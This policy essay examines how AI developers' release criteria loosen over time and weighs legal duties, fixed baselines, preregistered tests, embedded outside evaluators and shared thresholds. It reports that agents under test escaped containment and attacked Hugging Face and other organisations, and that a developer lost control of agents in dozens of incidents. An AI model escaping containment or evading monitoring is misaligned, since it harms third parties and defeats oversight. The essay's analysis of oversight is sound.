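In February 2026, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. This is the closest any case has come to testing the duty to follow a framework, though the group couldn't sue under SB 53. OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework at the time. In a similar dispute today, OpenAI could also argue that the law doesn't cover its Preparedness Framework.

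California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its controls and ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment. Its title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53.

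Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking court orders, repayment of improper gains, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. At that rate, 400 violations would equal the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27.

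This case is about how OpenAI contained and monitored models during testing. The complaint accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but criticises the company for removing them in experiments. A ruling could still affect release criteria indirectly. If a court decides that a company's general assurances about safety can violate consumer law, the promises in a safety framework might violate it too.

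The European Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that it was preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had both escaped from tests and attacked other organisations, and might open them in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies. The AI Act exempts research, so it is unclear how far it applies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers had disputed the Act's reach in October.

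These investigations would also be about containment, but they bear more directly on release criteria than the California suit does. Under the Code, a serious incident that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable is a reason to reassess the whole framework and update it without undue delay. The Commission could ask both companies whether they did this after the summer's attacks. Only the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, which came from a watchdog group, directly raised a company's duty to follow its own release criteria.

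### A duty to list every change

Zhu argues that both laws require the wrong thing when a developer revises its framework. SB 53 requires a justification, which a company can write without mentioning most of its edits. The Code requires a changelog, but a vague line about a group of commitments may satisfy it. Under Zhu's proposal, a developer would have to list each material change and state whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment, in a form readers could check against the text.

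There is no sign yet that the existing duty has made revisions clearer. Zhu's strict silent revision rate was 60% for three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for five afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect. An auditor who reads only the current framework will take every unannounced weakening as the normal standard. The AI Office is better placed because it receives each signatory's updates in full and could compile the lists itself.

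One objection is that companies would classify their own edits. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described disputed changes as clarifications, and a company that sincerely believes this would leave them off the list. A redline published alongside the list would let readers find the omissions. Zhu suggests that a redline alone would satisfy the duty, but it should not. By Zhu's own account, the redline for Anthropic's version 3.1 does not make clear whether two of the five material changes strengthened or weakened the policy.

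The list's length is a smaller problem. Anthropic's version 3.0 would have needed 86 entries, and a reader could miss the important ones, but the company could put changes to release criteria first. Writing the list would take very little work compared with testing a model, and staff who have just rewritten a policy should know what they changed.

A more worrying problem is that a duty to list edits, like the duty to comply, would fall most heavily on companies that make specific commitments. A framework of vague promises would produce a short list. The duty would also miss changes made without editing the text, such as OpenAI's narrower reading of its misalignment requirement in February 2026 or a decision by staff to use an easier test.

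These are reasons to want other checks, but none is a good reason to let developers leave changes out of the list. The proposal would be more useful with an earlier deadline than the 30 days in SB 53. Lawmakers could require the list before a developer applies a revised criterion to a release. In the October example, the public would then learn before the model went on sale that the mark had risen from 10 points to 15.

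## Reviewers, fixed reference points and shared thresholds

Zhu's proposed list of edits would not show that a criterion had loosened if its text stayed the same. This can happen when a developer compares each new model with the one before.

### Small steps that add up

Suppose a developer will release a model if it adds no more than 5% to the risk from its predecessor. Four successive models each add exactly 5%, so they all pass. But the increases compound, so the fourth model carries about 22% more risk than the model the series started from (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22). If the developer had instead allowed a total increase of 15% over that starting model, the second model would have passed at 10.25% and the third would have failed at 15.8%. Nobody can measure AI risk this precisely, which makes the drift harder to notice.

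Medical researchers call the equivalent problem in drug trials biocreep. When an effective treatment exists, giving patients a placebo is often unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one and try to show that it is not worse by more than a set margin. A slightly weaker drug may still be worth having if it is cheaper or safer. Suppose 60 in 100 patients recover on a placebo and 80 on drug A, and the margin is 8 points. Drug B, with 73 recoveries, passes against A, drug C, with 66, passes against B, and drug D, with 59, passes against C, although it is worse than the placebo.

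The remedy is to derive the margin from the original drug's advantage over a placebo. Drug A's advantage was 20 points, and a regulator might require every later drug to keep at least half of it. That means at least 70 recoveries, so B passes and C fails. If doctors have stopped using A and researchers have to test C against B, the margin shrinks to 3 points, because B has already lost 7 of the 10 points allowed. An AI developer could track cumulative increases in risk in the same way. Under the 15% limit, once two models have together raised risk by 10.25%, the third may add only about 4.3% to its predecessor's risk.

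The drift is harder to see when it happens across companies. If four companies release models in turn, and each accepts 5% more risk than the most dangerous model already on sale, risk again rises by 22% in total, though each company has taken only one step and none has edited its framework. OpenAI and Google guard against this in their weapons thresholds, which compare a model with the tools of 2021 and with a world without generative AI, respectively. But both companies let rivals' models count when they judge whether their own safeguards are good enough, so the baseline still moves when they decide whether to release a model.

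A fixed baseline doesn't stop other parts of the release criteria from changing, and it gets harder to use over time. Drug researchers have to assume that A would still beat a placebo by 20 points today, which may be false if, say, bacteria have become resistant to it. A developer that compares its model with the tools of 2021 needs volunteers who use only those tools, which is hard now that ordinary search engines show AI-written answers. The fixed comparison can also overstate the effect of one release if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Developers could publish comparisons with both the fixed baseline and current tools, but the release decision should depend on the fixed comparison, because only that one shows the total change since the baseline.

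### Settling the test before the result

Researchers who run clinical trials usually register their main measure of success before they start, so that they can't pick a more flattering one afterwards. An AI developer could likewise record in advance its tests, its pass marks, how hard it will try to draw out the model's abilities, and what it will do about each result. It wouldn't have to publish the test questions, which later models might learn if it did. It could leave the record with an outside reviewer, or publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record.

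This would catch any change to the test or pass mark between the start of testing and release. In the imaginary opening case, the company's biologists could still argue for replacing the planning exercise with laboratory work, but the new test would apply only from the next model, and the current model would keep its filters.

Registration doesn't stop a developer from choosing an easy test. It also fails when models outgrow every test the developer has, as happened to Anthropic's tests of AI research by 2026. The developer then has to use judgment, and can settle in advance only who will judge and what evidence they will look at.

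When a developer replaces a test, it can run both the old and the new one on several models to see how the scores correspond. Suppose a model has to score below 70 on the old test, and three earlier models scored 62, 70 and 81 on the old test and 18, 25 and 37 on the new one. The old limit of 70 then corresponds to about 25. If the developer sets the new limit at 40, it has relaxed the criterion, and anyone who has the six scores can see this. OpenAI did part of this when it ran its older Codex models on new hacking scenarios and reported Astra's results on retired biology tests.

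The method is cheap for automated tests but not for laboratory trials with volunteers. The two tests also need to measure roughly the same ability, and the developer has to run them the same way each time. Anthropic found with Opus 4 that even a different type of processor can change a score.

An outside organisation can choose the test instead of the developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model. A company that takes part can't switch to an easier exercise when its next model is due, though it can decline to take part again. The companies also decided which private information METR could make public.

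### Bodies that can object from inside

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could notice any of the five kinds of change, since its members can see the tests, the safeguards and the unreleased models. But OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations. The group also didn't prevent OpenAI's disputed reading of its misalignment rule for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company cited the group's judgment in its defence. OpenAI could make the group a stronger check by announcing each time leadership overrules it.

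Anthropic's equivalent, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is more independent of management. Its trustees elect most of the company's board. Since version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 29 April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report. Anthropic must also get the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and brief the trust regularly. This partly answers the complaint that the company assesses itself, because management can no longer pick a friendly reviewer on its own.

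The trust can also block a release if Anthropic's case for it relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models, since the trust and the board must both approve such a case. This directly checks a drifting baseline, which no other arrangement described here does. But the executives who want the release also write the case for it, and they can avoid needing the trust's approval by relying less on rivals and more on another argument.

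METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the staff survey too small, and its questions too coarse, to reveal much about the overall risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, and that METR had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

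A review of this kind can catch a weak test or a generous reading of the results, but it can't affect a release that has already happened. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month before METR's criticism appeared, and had again relied partly on a staff survey. An earlier review would still have been only advice, because Anthropic's executives make the decision.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

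For years, outside testers mostly saw a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about whether a company's monitoring covers everything its models do inside the company. A reviewer who works there can examine both early development and monitoring, and so could catch a change in coverage that leaves some internal models untested.

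Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models, with less access.

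The best evidence of what deep access can achieve comes from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study began in August, before the new arrangement. In a public report that month, Anthropic described the speedup as significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read the private version, which was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but said that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

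That difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling. To find it, somebody had to read the private estimate next to the public one. Comparing two versions of the policy would never reveal it, since the difference had nothing to do with the threshold's wording.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. METR's rough guess was that AI accounted for 80% of the increase. On that assumption, METR's range includes results on both sides of the threshold. If the rate doubled, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would multiply it by about 1.7, which is below the threshold. If the rate tripled and AI's share of the increase was the same,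 progress without AI would run at 1.4 times the old rate, and AI would multiply it by about 2.1, which satisfies the part of the threshold that concerns progress without AI.

The study also allows a crude check on an estimate Anthropic gave in April without explaining it, that large gains in staff productivity produce much smaller gains in overall progress. In informal polls in October, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's April figures imply that a twelvefold gain would make progress about 1.6 times faster, close to the multiple of 1.7 above. METR considered the polls very loose evidence, so the match could be luck.

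Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and identify where redactions mattered. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. The commercial reason is probably genuine, but it applies most strongly to the automated research threshold, where evidence of danger would also show other developers how to get ahead.

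Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't send its supervisor away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it free access to their models.

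Gyges is right about authority, but METR acted more independently in 2026 than the objection suggests. It publicly told Anthropic that one report did not support its conclusion and that another would have been clearer with a different number. The more serious worry is that METR may someday have to choose between publishing a damaging finding and keeping its access.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms at OpenAI are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

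| Reviewer | Access | Publication | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Results of its risk assessments | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
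| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and safety documents | One report | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models that only staff use |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and intermediate versions of the model from the largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
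| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Findings as the work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) fault the whole programme for the same limited access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

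The restriction on conversations matters especially for release criteria, because a changed test or a new reading of a rule may leave few written traces, and the person most likely to mention it is an employee who thought it was wrong. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

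OpenAI's terms for external assessors are still better than they were a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts requiring assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as an essential condition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners and its decision to do this without being forced, but maintains that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

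None of the published terms lets a reviewer stop a release. Transluce has the closest access to a body that can, because it will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes there. Timing could weaken even this route. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for its assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a security flaw, but a finding that OpenAI had relaxed a release criterion might reach the public only after the model was on sale.

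The four organisations will study whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice, which is understandable after the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI hasn't asked any of them to check whether it applies its High and Critical thresholds consistently from one model to the next. An assessor with the current access could do much of that job by comparing the internal report behind each rating with the one before it.

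### Why one company's threshold is hard to hold

Suppose two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same week, and good safeguards would take eight weeks to build. If only one company waits, it loses eight weeks of sales and attackers use its rival's model. If both have to wait, attackers get neither model and neither company falls behind the other. A company that would accept a wait imposed on both may still refuse to wait alone. It then has a reason to relax its rule or interpret it so that it doesn't apply.

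Common thresholds would remove part of this pressure, but developers' current thresholds differ a great deal. METR found capability thresholds in nine developers' policies in 2025, and described each policy as a distinct approach to managing risk. A model could therefore be above one company's threshold and below another's. If a regulator or an industry body set a single threshold, no developer could change the threshold's wording, baseline or coverage on its own. Developers could still change the test and the safeguards unless the shared rule specified those as well.

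In November 2026, Amodei proposed five elements for American legislation: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better versions of themselves without human guidance. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

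Anthropic is trying out a rule that after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research that improves later ones. If each generation takes 20 weeks and nothing else continues during the wait, the delay slows progress by about 9%. If each generation takes two weeks, the same delay halves the pace. A fixed wait therefore slows progress most when progress is fastest, which is when Amodei thinks people most need time. The wait is also easy to check, since METR's study of Anthropic used the date on which a model became available to most staff.

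Amodei calls his legislative plan an early outline. Any law based on it would have to define which models advance the frontier, how fast is too fast, and who measures the pace. A company could avoid the 14-day rule by describing a model as an upgrade, as developers have sometimes done to avoid full tests. An American law wouldn't bind developers in China, a limit Amodei acknowledged in September by calling for coordination with Beijing on safety. Competitors may reasonably suspect a leading company of proposing rules that suit its existing practices.

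OpenAI made its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It goes further than OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which called in September for common measurements and for linked national and international standards. *People must remain in control of the future* argues for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold, and the first check would be how well people can monitor a model.

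OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Testers could use the same hidden text for every company and every generation, which would make perplexity a good fixed reference point. But it is a poor measure of danger, because further training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, and two models with equal scores can differ greatly in what they know about weapons.

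OpenAI's proposal leaves the most important details open. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis by ai-today.org, points out that the proposal specifies neither the first cutoff nor the evidence a developer would need to pass the monitoring check. An agreement would also have to name who reviews that evidence and who can order a pause. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair to the current text, since no existing model would clearly fail it, but a numerical cutoff and a named decision-maker would turn the proposal into a real rule.

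The word "evolving" would still be a problem. OpenAI wants the limits to rise as confidence in safety improves and as human capabilities grow. People become more capable partly by using AI, so each model could raise the limit for its successor, and the shared threshold would drift as happened in the drug trials. The developers could prevent this by measuring people who work without AI and using the result as the reference point for every later model.
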